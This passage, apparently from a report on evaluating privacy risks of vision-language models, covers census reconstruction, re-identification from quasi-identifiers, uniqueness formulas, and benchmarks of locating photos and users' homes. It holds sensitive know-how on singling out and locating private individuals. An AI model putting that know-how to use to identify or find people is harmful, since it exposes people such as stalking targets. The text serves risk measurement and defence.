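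On a block with nine white residents and one Asian resident, a guesser who always says "white" is right for 90% of residents. If the Asian resident's record were removed, the census tables would show nine white people, and any guess about that resident based on the neighbours would be wrong. If an attacker still guesses correctly, the information came from the resident's own census form. Abowd and colleagues therefore singled out people who differed from the most common race and ethnicity on their block, who were the only person there of their sex and age band, and whose block had only one possible reconstruction.

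| Method | Right, all matched people | Right, atypical and unique people |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed records | 41.2% | 95.4% |
| Commonest answer on the block | 45.9% | 3.3% |
| Guessing in proportion to the block's make-up | 39.9% | 20.9% |

The 3.3% is not very informative because these people were selected for not fitting the most common answer. The proportional guesser is the fairer comparison, and the reconstruction beat it by more than 74 percentage points. When the researchers applied the bureau's 2020 system, which is based on differential privacy, to the 2010 responses, the attack's success on these people fell to about 21.7%, close to proportional guessing. An enhanced version of the older protection, which swapped half of all households to other locations, still left the success rate at 76.4%. This measure evidently distinguishes a strong protection from a weak one, which the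 overall percentages could not do. Most of the researchers were current or former bureau employees, and the bureau was defending its new system against critics. Outsiders can rerun the reconstruction from public data, but only the bureau can check the results against the real answers.

For a photo test, the equivalent group is people whose true attribute differs from the most likely answer for someone in their position, such as a pensioner in a student district or a left-hander anywhere. A model that gets these people right cannot simply be giving the most likely answer. But a model that labels everyone left-handed would identify every left-hander, so the evaluator must also count false positives among everyone else.

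Bun, Carmosino and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Demographic Coherence*, give another reason to look at subgroups: an average over a whole population can hide harm to vulnerable people within it. They trained a predictor on a dataset without names or locations and found that it was substantially more likely to classify someone with a cognitive disability as having one if that person's record was in that dataset.

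### Choosing a control for a photo

Anonymeter compares people inside a dataset with people outside it. A private person's details were presumably never in a VLM's training data, so the control has to use the same person and change the model's input.

The simplest control is to give the most common answer every time. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) reports tests of attacks that try to extract facts about people from a model trained on their records. Always guessing the most common value beat three published attacks in three of four settings. It can be hard to decide which population's most common answer to use. Anthropic's researchers guessed New York City because many of their Twitter users lived there, but on a worldwide sample that guess would nearly always be wrong, which would make the model look better than it is.

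Asking the same question without the image shows how much a model can infer from the wording and its assumptions about people in general, which can be substantial. In *MMGist* (2026), models that saw only the text correctly answered 51.2% of the questions in MMMU, a widely used test of expert knowledge with images. Models in *HumanVQA* (2026) scored 49–60% without the image and 57–94% with it. Careful question-writing can nearly remove the problem. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) used questions that models answered correctly 40–69% of the time with the image and only 5–9% without it.

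Many models behave abnormally when the image is missing. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), GPT-5.5 returned an empty response to 78.9% of image-free questions. If the evaluator marks those as wrong, the control rate drops sharply and the photo appears to reveal far more than it did. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), the open model LLaVA was scored as answering "no" to all 300 yes-or-no questions when it had no image. Its accuracy was 50% because half the correct answers were "no", but always answering "no" to a question about a rare illness would have scored close to 100%.

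Giving the model **another person's image** avoids this, because the model still sees an ordinary photo and answers as it usually would. The evaluator shuffles the photos among the test subjects, so that the model answers questions about Ruth from Omar's photo, and scores the answers against the facts about Ruth. If the model still does well, its success did not depend on having the right photo. The evaluator can also shuffle photos only within a group, such as photos of student rooms, to learn what a photo reveals beyond the fact that its owner is a student.

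The last option is to tell the model only the country. This suits accounts that state their country openly, because guesses based on national averages then get no credit. If nobody would know the country without the photo, however, this control gives the model part of what the photo revealed and so understates the gain. The choice of control depends on what the intruder already knows. For most tests, it makes sense to use the most common answer among people who share the facts already public about the target as the baseline, and to run the shuffled photos as a check. The image-free run is still useful for finding badly worded questions.

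### Why overall accuracy misleads when one answer dominates

In Cormode's survey, 13% of people had the most common occupation and 45% had the most common marital status. A model that was right half the time on each would have a gain of 0.43 on occupation but only 0.09 on marital status. Pooling the two hides this difference, and the pooled control rate depends on how many questions of each type the test contains.

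When an attribute is more lopsided, the choice of control can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a test covers 90 right-handed and 10 left-handed people, and the model calls 10 of them left-handed, of whom 4 really are. It is right about 4 left-handers and 84 right-handers, or 88% of people. Always answering "right-handed" would be right for 90%, so the gain over the most common answer is −0.2 and the photos seem to be of no use. If the photos were shuffled, the model would still call 10% of people left-handed, but at random, and would be right 82% of the time on average. The gain over that control is 0.33.

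The model found 4 of the 10 left-handers, where chance would have found 1, so the photos did reveal something about those people. But it also labelled 6 right-handers as left-handed, and a user who sees only the model's answers can't tell which of the 10 "left-handed" labels are correct. For an attribute like handedness, an evaluator should report how many of the atypical people the model found and how many of its atypical answers were wrong, because the 88% accuracy figure doesn't show either.

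## How few inferred facts are enough to single someone out?

If a model infers from a photo that a resident of a town of 200,000 people is left-handed, it narrows the candidates to about 20,000, which is too many to identify her. If it also infers that she is in her late thirties, teaches physics and plays the bagpipes, she may be the only person left. Each of these facts is a quasi-identifier, which identifies nobody by itself but can do so in combination with others. Long before models could infer such facts from photos, researchers were counting how few it takes to single someone out.

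### Hiding in a group

The usual measure is k, the number of people who share a combination of quasi-identifiers. In a k-anonymous dataset with k = 5, an intruder can't tell which of at least five matching records belongs to the target.

Hiding someone in a group of five protects them less than it seems to, because all five may have the same secret. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) prints twelve sample patient records without names. Two belong to Black women born in 1965 who live in the same ZIP code (the US postcode), and both have hypertension. If the table gave only the year of birth, nobody could tell the two records apart, but a neighbour who knew that one of these women was in the data would still learn that she had hypertension. The neighbour would learn less about either of the two Black women born in 1964 in that ZIP code, because the table lists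 obesity for one and chest pain for the other, even though the group size, k, is 2 in both cases. Later refinements such as l-diversity partly address this by requiring each group to contain several different values of the sensitive attribute.

A model can reveal something private about a person in a photo without identifying which person they are. Suppose a picture shows eight people from behind in a community hall, and a model infers from the leaflets on the chairs that they are at a meeting for compulsive gamblers. The model may be unable to tell which of the eight is Daniel, but anyone who knows he was in the hall can now learn why he was there. An evaluator who reports only the size of the group would record k = 8 and miss this disclosure.

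### Birth dates and phone masts

Sweeney estimated from 1990 US census counts that ZIP code, sex and full date of birth were probably enough to single out 87% of Americans. The figure was 53% with town instead of ZIP code, and 18% with county. Many US states released hospital data containing these or similar facts, and voter lists gave the same facts alongside people's names. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20.

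Sweeney's 87% estimate is probably too high. For each ZIP code and age group, Sweeney compared the number of residents with the number of possible combinations of sex and birth date. For ages 19 to 24 there are 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 combinations, so Sweeney counted everyone of that age as likely to be unique if their ZIP code had no more than 4,380 such residents. But if 4,380 people are spread at random over 4,380 combinations, only about 37% of them have one to themselves. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, calculated how many people would have a birth date that nobody else of their sex in their ZIP code had, and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle could not explain the discrepancy without more detail on Sweeney's methods, but the counting rule probably accounts for a good part of it.

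Golle's results for less exact birth dates bear more directly on photos.

| What an intruder knows besides sex | Unique within county | Unique within ZIP code |
|---|---|---|
| The year someone was born | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| The month and the year | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| The exact date | 14.8% | 63.3% |

A model that estimates someone's age from their face or bookshelf might be accurate only to within a few years, which is less precise than even the first row. The typical American under 50 shares their sex, ZIP code and year of birth with about 200 people. But a photo of a cake with "40" on it, posted on the day of the party, may reveal the full date of birth, which reduces the expected number of other people who match from about 200 to about 0.5.

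Places and times narrow the field even faster. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye and colleagues analysed 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people, which gave the hour of each call or message and the mast that handled it. Four of these points, picked at random from a person's records, were enough to distinguish 95% of people from everyone else. The figure varies with the data, and *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports that four points single out nearly 75% of phone users in Shenzhen. A larger population does not give much protection, though. For locations accurate to about a square kilometre and an hour, *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* gives a lower bound of 22% for the risk, far above the 5% that the United Nations' Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts.

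Someone who posts four photos, each on the day it was taken, may reveal four such points if a model can locate each photo precisely enough. Anyone with access to phone records could then pick out that person's trace. A stranger has no record of where everyone was, so the four points may not help a stranger identify the person, even if they are unique.

A unique combination of facts leads to a name only if some record lists the two together. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) describes a later test in which Sweeney's team tried to name about 579 volunteers who had shared their DNA for research, along with their ZIP code, sex and date of birth. Using voter rolls and other public records, the team named 241 of them, or 42%, and nearly all the names were right. Golle's 63% would suggest that about 365 of the volunteers had a unique combination, so more than a hundred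 of those people may have gone unnamed because no available list included them.

### Unique in the sample, or unique in the town?

*Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) gives the example of a health insurer that publishes anonymised records of 1,000 of its 100,000 customers in California. John Doe's employer finds only one record that matches his sex, birth date and ZIP code, and it also describes a failed cancer treatment. The insurer replies that the record could belong to one of the 99,000 customers it left out. To tell whether the record is Doe's, the employer needs to know whether he is unique in the population, not just in the sample.

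If p is the share of people who have Doe's combination of facts, and n is the size of the population, the chance that he is unique is

ξ = (1 − p)^(n−1),

and the chance that a match with his details is really him is

κ = (1 − (1 − p)^n) / (np).

Rocher and colleagues call κ correctness. It is always at least as high as ξ, because an intruder can pick the right person by luck. If two other people share Doe's details, he isn't unique, but an intruder who picks one of the three at random will be right a third of the time.

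It is hard to estimate p because most combinations never occur in a small sample. Rocher and colleagues used a statistical model that learns from the sample how common each value is and how strongly each pair of attributes is correlated. They tested it on 210 populations built from census and survey data, where they could check the answer. When the model saw only 1% of a population, its estimate of the share of unique people was off by about four percentage points on average. Of the people it rated more than 95% likely to be unique, about 6.7% were not.

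They also reconsidered the best-known case in the field. In 1997 Sweeney had found the medical records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, from his ZIP code, sex and date of birth. Rocher and colleagues estimate that Weld had a 58% chance of being unique and that Sweeney's match had a 77% chance of being right. If the records had also listed his number of children, which was five, the match would have been 99.8% certain. With 15 demographic attributes, they calculate, 99.98% of people in Massachusetts would be unique. (Their abstract gives the figure for Americans in general.)

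Evaluators of VLMs can easily mistake uniqueness within a test group for uniqueness in the wider population. If a model's description of a photo's owner fits only one of 500 volunteers, it may still fit dozens of other people in the city where the volunteers live.

### Four facts in a town of 200,000

Suppose that a model infers four facts about the owner of an account, who lives in a town of 200,000 people. They are the owner's sex (which 1 person in 2 shares), five-year age band (1 in 15), occupation (1 in 50) and a rare hobby (1 in 200). If the facts are independent of one another, the share of people who fit all four is

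p = 1/2 × 1/15 × 1/50 × 1/200 = 1/300,000.

Among the 199,999 other residents, the expected number who fit is therefore 0.67. The first formula gives the owner a 51% chance of being unique. By the second, someone picking at random from a list of everyone who fits would pick the owner 73% of the time.

The hobby narrows the search most. Without it, about 133 other residents fit the description. A model that can infer only sex, age and occupation therefore leaves more than a hundred candidates, however accurate it is, while one that recognises an unusual object on a shelf may leave just one.

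This assumes that the model is right about everything, which it won't be. Suppose it gets the sex right for 94.5% of people, the age band for 74.4% and the occupation for 77.4%, which are realistic rates for tests on photos. If the errors are independent, it gets all three right for only 0.945 × 0.744 × 0.774 = 54% of people. For simplicity, we take the hobby as certain because the bagpipes are in plain view.

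A description with a mistake rules out the real owner but may still fit someone else. Out of 100 such accounts, the model describes 54 owners correctly, and about 28 of those descriptions fit nobody else in town. The other 46 descriptions are wrong, and if the wrong answers are about as common among residents as the right ones, about 16 of those descriptions fit exactly one resident, who is not the owner. So a user who finds exactly one match has the wrong person more than a third of the time, and can't tell this from the match itself.

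A careful user would allow for mistakes in the inferred facts by looking for everyone with the hobby who fits at least two of the other three. That list would include about 43 people besides the owner, but the owner would be on it 92% of the time. Someone with a reason to look, such as a former partner, could check 43 names in an evening. An evaluation that counts only exact matches would miss this risk.

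### Typical people and unusual people

Facts about a person are seldom independent. Suppose the hobby is building model railways. One resident in 200 may do it, but among retired men in their late sixties it might be one in 20. The expected number of other matches for such a man is then 6.7 instead of 0.67, so he is almost certainly not unique. Among nurses in their twenties it might be one in 2,000, which leaves 0.067 expected matches for such a nurse and a 94% chance that she is unique. Multiplying as if the facts were independent gives both of them a 51% chance, which overstates the risk for people whose facts commonly occur together and understates it for people whose facts rarely do.

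Sweeney points out that one ZIP code in Chicago consisted mainly of a retirement community and had fewer than 12 residents under 65. Knowing that someone is under 65 normally does little to identify them, but in that ZIP code it is nearly enough.

A model's errors also tend to occur together. If it mistakes a teacher for a student, for example, it will probably get the person's age wrong too. With the accuracies above, all three facts could be right for as few as 46% of people, if the model never makes two mistakes about the same person, or as many as 74%, if its mistakes overlap as much as possible. Evaluators can measure the actual figure by recording, for each person, whether the model got all three facts right.

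### Why small tests flatter

The same four facts, all correct and independent, look very different depending on how many people the evaluator searches.

| People searched | Expected others who fit | Chance of being unique | Chance that a match is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| 20,000 | 0.07 | 94% | 97% |
| 200,000 | 0.67 | 51% | 73% |
| 2,000,000 | 6.7 | 0.1% | 15% |

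In a test on 1,000 volunteers, these facts would appear to identify people uniquely, but in a city of two million they would mostly lead to the wrong person.

*A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) offers a way to predict this decline from a small test. The evaluator measures correctness, the average success rate when a technique tries to match each person in a group to the right record in that group. They do this at several small group sizes and fit a curve with two parameters. The first, entropy, is the amount of information in the clues, in bits, where each bit halves the number of people who fit. The second, tail complexity, describes how unevenly people are spread over the possible combinations of clues. It is −1 when every combination is equally common and 1 when the distribution has a heavy tail, with some very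 common combinations and a great many rare ones. If a technique is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% among 1,000, the fitted curve predicts about 21% among 10,000.

Entropy alone does not determine whether a set of facts will single someone out. A popular rule of thumb holds that 33 bits are enough to identify anyone on Earth, because 2^33 is about 8.6 billion, but this assumes that people are spread evenly over the combinations of facts. With 40 bits, the predicted correctness for the world's population is 99% if the tail complexity is 0 but only 45% if it is 1. The rule can fail even if all combinations are equally likely. The four facts in the town example carry about 18.2 bits, more than the 17.6 bits needed to number all 200,000 residents. Yet about half of the residents would share their combination with somebody, because people fall into combinations at random instead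 of each being assigned a different one.

Tail complexity also affects how quickly a technique gets worse as the population grows. Rocher and colleagues compared Google's face recognition system, FaceNet, with a method that identifies authors by writing style. The two do about equally well among 100 people. The writing method's accuracy drops sharply beyond 100 to 1,000 people, and among all the internet users of a country it might find only a few people with very unusual styles. Faces have a much heavier tail, and the curve predicts that FaceNet would still recognise 62% of people from one photo in a world population of 7.53 billion.

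The 62% is a long extrapolation, since the largest group in the face data had a million people. Rocher and colleagues checked their method on 476 sets of measurements. For machine-learning techniques, including those for faces and writing, the typical error was about 10 percentage points when the real group was ten times larger than the test, and about 23 points when it was a thousand times larger. They proved their formula only for exact matching, where each person's clues never change. For other kinds of matching, they rely on how well the curve fits the data, which was usually much better than the alternatives they tried. An evaluator who tests a VLM on 1,000 people could make a decent forecast for a small town, but only a rough one for a city of a million.

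Researchers have occasionally measured directly how accuracy falls as the number of candidates grows. In *Re-pseudonymization Strategies for Smart Meter Data Are Not Robust*, Cretu, Rusu and de Montjoye (2024) trained a neural network to recognise a household from a week of its electricity use. It picked the right household 54.5% of the time among 5,139 households and 29.2% among 67,000. Some earlier researchers tested their methods on 53 households or fewer, where high scores are much easier to get.

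The scaling law also depends on the right person being in the group. This is true by design in a test with volunteers, but someone with a stranger's photo may be searching a town where the stranger has never lived. Correctness is then zero, and the tool may still return a match. It therefore makes sense to deliberately leave some photo owners off the list and count how often the model still names someone.

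### Can a language model estimate k?

Nobody has a table of every resident's hobbies, but language models have learned many statistics about how common things are. *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2025) uses these statistics to estimate how many people in the world fit what someone has written about themselves. Suppose a woman writes that she works in tech in a certain town and is a mother. The paper's method, BRANCH, has the model put these facts in a sensible order and identify which of them affect one another. The model then turns each fact into a question, such as what share of the town's tech workers are mothers, and answers it from what it learned in training. Finally, the program multiplies the answers by the town's population.

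The ordering lets the method account for facts that tend to occur together. In one example, a woman writes that she is autistic and has social anxiety. OpenAI's o3-mini, reasoning in its usual way, multiplied by 10%, the rate of social anxiety in the general population, although the rate among autistic people is about 50%. Such mistakes made up about a quarter of models' errors without BRANCH.

Zheng and colleagues tested BRANCH, a method for estimating k, the number of people who match the details in a text, on Reddit posts and ChatGPT conversations. With BRANCH, o3-mini came within a factor of five of the answer annotators had worked out from public statistics for 72.6% of texts, against 59.1% without it. An error of that size is acceptable for most purposes but not when k is small, because a k of 1 identifies the person while a k of 5 leaves five candidates. Without BRANCH, o3-mini once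 estimated 2.5 million people when the right answer was one. Repeating the estimate helps show how reliable it is. When GPT-4o gave similar answers over five runs of BRANCH, it was within a factor of five 86% of the time, compared with 49% when its answers varied widely. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may well do better.

A result of k = 1 means that somebody who already knew all these facts about the writer, such as a friend or a colleague, could recognise the writer, not that anyone on the internet could find them. This may be the relevant measure of the danger from a stalker, but it overstates the danger from a stranger.

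Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, applied a simplified version to questions that people type into chatbots. They wanted a small model on the user's device to rewrite each question to fit more people before a stronger model saw it. They warn that nobody has checked their estimates against real population figures. They also note that BRANCH often makes k too low because it treats some related facts as independent. They accept this, since a cautious estimate suits a privacy tool. But for people who don't fit the pattern, like the nurse with the model railway, the same simplification makes k too high.

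Both versions work on text, and there seems to be no published equivalent for images. The multiplication would carry over easily because it only needs a list of facts, but that list is harder to get from a photo. Somebody who writes "I'm a nurse" almost certainly is one, whereas a model that infers the job from a lanyard on a hook is guessing. Zheng and colleagues even gave their models the relevant facts already labelled. An image version would have to estimate k for each plausible reading of the photo, along with how likely that reading is. Otherwise it could confidently report k = 1 for someone who doesn't own the account.

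There are also no statistics on many of the most telling details in a photo, such as a hand-painted mural of a heron in a kitchen. When Li and colleagues' estimator has too little information to work out a starting population, it uses 400 million, roughly the number of English speakers. An image version that did the same could rate a photo of the heron kitchen as almost perfectly anonymous, although anyone who had eaten there would recognise it.

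## How precisely can models tell where a photo was taken?

The calculations for the town of 200,000 people assumed that the town was known. Someone with a stranger's photo has to find the town first, and a model that can do this rules out almost everyone on Earth before using any hobbies as clues. Location guesses are also fairly easy to score, though it is harder to decide how much a given error matters. A phone usually saves the coordinates with each picture, so an evaluator can strip them from the file, ask a model to estimate them and measure how far off it is.

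### Scoring a miss

Most evaluators report the share of guesses that fall within a few fixed distances. Grainge and colleagues, for example, use 1 km for a street, 25 km for a city, 200 km for a region and 750 km for a country. Many evaluators also report an average error, and the choice between the median and the mean can change the result greatly. In *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang and Cheng (2025) tested models on 300 street panoramas from the world's most populous cities. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 1 km on 49% of them, so its median error was just over 1 km, but its mean error was 141 km.

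Zhang and Cheng think the gap between the mean and median error arises because the models depend on decisive clues. A model that recognises a railway station places the photo almost exactly, but one that has only "Spanish colonial architecture" to go on may pick Mexico City, Lima or Madrid, and is unlikely to miss by only 200 km. Guesses therefore tend to be either very good or very bad, and a few errors of several thousand kilometres pull the mean far above the median.

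Another common measure comes from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players see a Google Street View scene and mark on a map where they think it is. Researchers at Stanford worked out the scoring rule from the game's behaviour:

points = 5,000 × exp(−d / 1,492.7),

where d is the error in kilometres. A guess 200 km away earns 4,373 points and one 2,000 km away earns 1,309, which is a sensible difference in a game played across the whole world. But a guess 500 m away earns 4,998 points and one 5 km away earns 4,983. Someone looking for a particular house would care a lot about that difference, and the score almost ignores it.

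*Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, 2026), a test by the investigative group Bellingcat, added a logarithmic score from 0 to 100. A tenfold reduction in error always counts the same, so going from 5 km to 500 m is worth as much as going from 500 km to 50 km.

The choice of score can decide which model ranks first. Fact-checkers at the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper) gave six models and tools ten photos from colleagues' phones, each from a different country (*明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？*, 2026). The free version of ChatGPT had a median error of 0.39 km, but the chatbot Doubao and the commercial photo-location service GeoSeer both earned more GeoGuessr points in total. They were less precise on most photos but more consistent across all ten. One guess on the wrong continent loses nearly all of a photo's 5,000 points, which are a tenth of the possible total. The fact-checkers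 ran the test only once and warn that the results may be partly due to chance.

### California's line and a score in bits

California's privacy law gives special protection to "precise geolocation", meaning location data that comes from a device and can place a person within a radius of 1,850 feet (564 m), an area of about one square kilometre. *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses this distance as a pass mark for DoxBench, its set of 500 photos from California. The threshold is useful because legislators chose it for privacy reasons. However, a model that passes has not necessarily helped anyone break the law, because a guess based on what a photo shows may not count as data from a device.

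Luo and colleagues also propose a single score called GLARE, which is meant to combine how often a model answers with how accurate its answers are. It estimates how much an answer shrinks the area that somebody would have to search, in bits, where each bit halves the area:

GLARE = 100 × [H + v × log₂(A / (π × median × mean))].

Here v is the share of photos for which the model gives a usable answer, A is the Earth's land area (Luo and colleagues use 148 million square km), and the median and mean are those of the model's errors in kilometres. H depends only on v, and is zero if the model answers every photo and at its maximum of one bit if it answers half of them.

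Suppose a model answers every photo, so H is zero, and its median error is 10 km and its mean error is 100 km. The remaining search area is π × 10 × 100, or about 3,142 square km, the area of a circle with a radius of 31.6 km. That is about 1/47,110 of the world's land, and log₂ of 47,110 is about 15.52. Multiplying by 100 gives a GLARE of about 1,552.

Luo and colleagues multiply their results by 100 to make comparisons easier, but label them "bits", which is misleading. About 47 actual bits are enough to identify a single square metre of land, so no photo could reveal 1,552 bits about where it was taken.

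A more serious problem is the assumption that a photo is equally likely to come from any piece of land, when people take far more photos in Los Angeles than in the Sahara. All 500 DoxBench photos come from California, which makes up roughly 1/366 of the world's land. Knowing only that a photo was taken there provides about 8.5 bits, more than half of the 15.5 in the example. Much of a model's score may therefore reflect something that a person who knew the photographer would already know, and GLARE has no control baseline to subtract it.

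Merging everything into one number also conceals differences that matter to the person in the photo. These are some of Luo and colleagues' results when each guesser could give one answer per photo:

| Guesser | Photos answered | Median error when it answered | Within 564 m, of all photos | GLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without expertise | 99% | 37 km | 6.0% | 1,310 |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.4 km | 6.0% | 390 |
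| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 6.1 km | 13.8% | 1,647 |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 4.4 km | 17.4% | 1,634 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 4.6 km | 19.7% | 1,702 |

The share of all photos located within a short distance is easier to interpret than GLARE scores or median error. GPT-4o and the human guessers located the same share of photos to within 564 m, California's threshold, but the humans' GLARE score is more than three times as high because they nearly always answered. GPT-4.1 also has a slightly higher GLARE score than GPT-5, even though GPT-5 met California's threshold more often. GPT-4o's median error of 0.4 km is misleading because it covers only the 13% of photos that the model chose to answer.

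### One kilometre in a city and one kilometre in the country

Distance error alone does not measure exposure, because the number of people within a given radius depends on population density. A circle with a radius of 1 km covers 3.14 square km. At 28,000 people per square km, about the density of Manhattan, it contains roughly 88,000 people. In countryside with 5 people per square km, it contains about 16.

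A less accurate guess can therefore expose someone more than a more accurate one. A guess 10 km off in that countryside leaves about 1,570 residents to consider, while a guess 200 m off in the dense city leaves about 3,500. An evaluator can account for this by using a population map to count the residents within each guess's error distance. This count is the k from the previous section, based on location alone.

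A location estimate can also be combined with other facts, as in the town example, where sex, age band, occupation and a rare hobby together fit one person in 300,000. Among the 88,000 people in the 1 km circle in Manhattan, the expected number of others who fit is about 0.3, so even there the location and those four facts would probably leave one candidate.

These counts assume that the user knows how far off the guess might be. A model usually returns one pair of coordinates, with no indication of whether they are 300 m from the right house or on the wrong continent. Geo-Sleuth, an open-source tool that The Paper also tested, attaches an estimated error radius and a confidence rating to each answer. An evaluator can check these estimates, and their accuracy may matter nearly as much as that of the coordinates.

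### 6,000 photos from Flickr

In September 2026 Anthropic published results from a much larger test. Its researchers took 6,000 Flickr photos with reliable coordinates from across the continents and removed images that nobody could place, such as extreme close-ups. The models had to answer from the picture alone, without search or other tools.

| Model | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
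| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, have almost the same median error, but Kimi K3 placed 1.7 times as many photos within 1 km of their true location. The right-hand column matters more to someone whose front door is in the picture. Even the best model was off by more than 1 km on over three-quarters of the photos.

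In one example, a photo shows a pub called the Stag's Head in Cape Town. Mythos 5 combined the name with other clues and identified the city correctly. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 associated the name with a better-known pub in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 answered Wellington, but Opus 5 answered Melbourne. All three models could read the sign, and Anthropic attributes the improvement from Opus to Mythos to better world knowledge and vision.

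Anthropic concludes that the best models are approaching superhuman ability at locating outdoor photos. It had no human results on the same photos, so it compared the models with published figures from 458 competitive GeoGuessr matches. The median error was 151 km for players in the top division (the best 0.01%), 174 km for the next group, and 1,714 km for the mid-level Gold Division. By this comparison, both Mythos models were far more accurate than the top division.

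But the players and the models were doing different tasks. The players could turn around and move along the road, which gave them more information than a single frame. Their locations may also have been harder to identify, because Street View covers many featureless roads, while people who post on Flickr tend to photograph places worth photographing. We can't tell which difference matters more until good players attempt the same 6,000 photos. The claim may well be true, and the margin for the Mythos models is large, but this comparison can't establish it.

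*Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that collections like Flickr's also let models score well on location tests partly by recognising the photographer, since photos by one person often share a camera, habits and a home region. In four of the five standard test sets examined, between 56% and 98% of the test photos came from photographers whose other photos were in the collections that specialised location tools train on or search. When the researchers removed photos so that no photographer appeared in both the test set and the collection, the share of street-level photos that a specialised method called PLONK placed in the right country fell from 73% to 47%. Removing the same number of photos at random barely changed the results.

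General-purpose VLMs do not use those collections, so they kept their scores and rose to first and second place on both test sets that Jiang and colleagues reworked. Older rankings therefore understated how dangerous general models are compared with specialised tools. This matters because far more people have a chatbot than a specialised location tool.

A score is less certain when a few photographers took many of the test photos. Im2GPS3k, a widely used Flickr test set, has 2,997 photos by only 198 people, and ten of them took about a third of the photos. If a model happens to be accurate in one prolific photographer's home town, its score rises for a reason that has little to do with photos in general. Jiang and colleagues account for this by resampling photographers instead of photos when they calculate margins of error. With 6,000 unrelated photos, the margin on a figure like 23.7% would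 be about one percentage point, but it would be wider if a few photographers supplied many of them.

### From where a photo was taken to where someone lives

Photo tests measure how close a model's guess is to where the picture was taken, but Anthropic's test on Twitter posts measured how close it was to the user's home. The researchers defined a user's home as the centre of the small cluster of points from which that user sent most of their messages, and 1,697 users had a home by this definition. With a search tool, the median error ranged from 20.1 km for Mythos Preview to 31.3 km for Sonnet 5, compared with 727 km for always guessing New York City.

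A guess that is off by 20 km usually identifies the right metropolitan area but nothing more precise. For 135 users, or 8%, at least one of the six models reliably guessed a location within 1 km of home. The researchers found that 95 of these users had largely disclosed where they lived by naming a dormitory, a venue or a street. Another 17 revealed it only through indirect clues in their writing, such as slang and mentions of local television, transit lines and sports teams. The researchers attributed the remaining 23 mostly to luck, since a model that guesses the centre of a city will sometimes be close to a user's home.

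The models located the homes of only about 1% of the users to within 1 km by inference in the strict sense. On a platform with hundreds of millions of users, that share would still be millions of people. Anthropic suspects that its safeguards held the models back, because they blocked searches that quoted the posts and kept the models from building up a picture of a user over several rounds.

The models were far better at identifying the right city in the text test than in the photo test, but far better at identifying the right street in the photo test. This fits Zhang and Cheng's account of decisive clues. A week of posts contains many weak hints about a region that add up, while a photo often contains either one detail that is enough to determine the location or little useful information.

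### 52 photos that nobody had published

Bellingcat, which verifies photos and videos as part of its investigations, ran its own test of Anthropic's claim in October 2026. Postma and Ramalho used 52 photos that had never appeared on the internet, so the models could not have memorised them or found them through a search. They deliberately included difficult photos and asked each model for a single pair of coordinates.

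Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Several models placed at least 10 of the 52 photos (19%) within 1 km, and the best ones placed more than half within 25 km. The 19% figure is close to what Anthropic found for its stronger models on Flickr photos. With so few photos, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, so the agreement is reassuring but not strong evidence. A few missing answers also affect the totals. For example, GeoSeer's fast version declined four photos as unsuitable.

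Postma and Ramalho found big improvements over their two rounds of tests in 2025, but progress was not steady. According to a reprint of the August round by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), OpenAI's new GPT-5 models did worse than some of the models they replaced. In one test, GPT-5 Pro placed a beach in the wrong country. An evaluator has to test the current version of a chatbot to know what it can do, because the previous version's score is an unreliable guide.

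The researchers still think people are necessary, because no model came close to finding the exact spot every time. An investigator has to show that a picture comes from one particular street corner, and a military user who gets it wrong may kill the wrong people. Someone looking for a former partner can manage with less accuracy, because he may already know which part of the country she moved to and can go and look at several places. A model that is right about one photo in five would be of little use to Bellingcat without a person checking its answers, but it would still be quite dangerous to her if she posts often.

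People are also poor judges of which photos are safe to post. The Paper's fact-checkers ranked ten photos by difficulty before testing the tools on them. They rated a street beside the Los Angeles Hall of Justice, with a legible bus stop sign, as the easiest. It came seventh in the tools' combined scores, mainly because Gemini placed it in Japan. The tools scored best on a photo from Spain that the fact-checkers had ranked in the middle, and all six located it to within 1 km. People who remove obvious clues from a photo before posting it may therefore remove the wrong ones.

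### Photos that show someone's home

Luo and colleagues built DoxBench because earlier tests mostly used landmarks, tourist sights and street scenes. They took the photos themselves with iPhones in six parts of California, including San Francisco, Los Angeles and San Diego, and posed for more than 100 scenes. This gave them exact coordinates without exposing strangers.

The photos fall into three levels of risk. Level 1 photos show an identifiable person away from home, which reveals where that person was at one moment. Level 2 photos show a home or its immediate surroundings with nobody identifiable, and level 3 photos show an identifiable person in or just outside a home. A separate group contains reflections in cars and windows, similar to a 2019 case in which a stalker worked out a Japanese singer's address from a reflection in her eyes.

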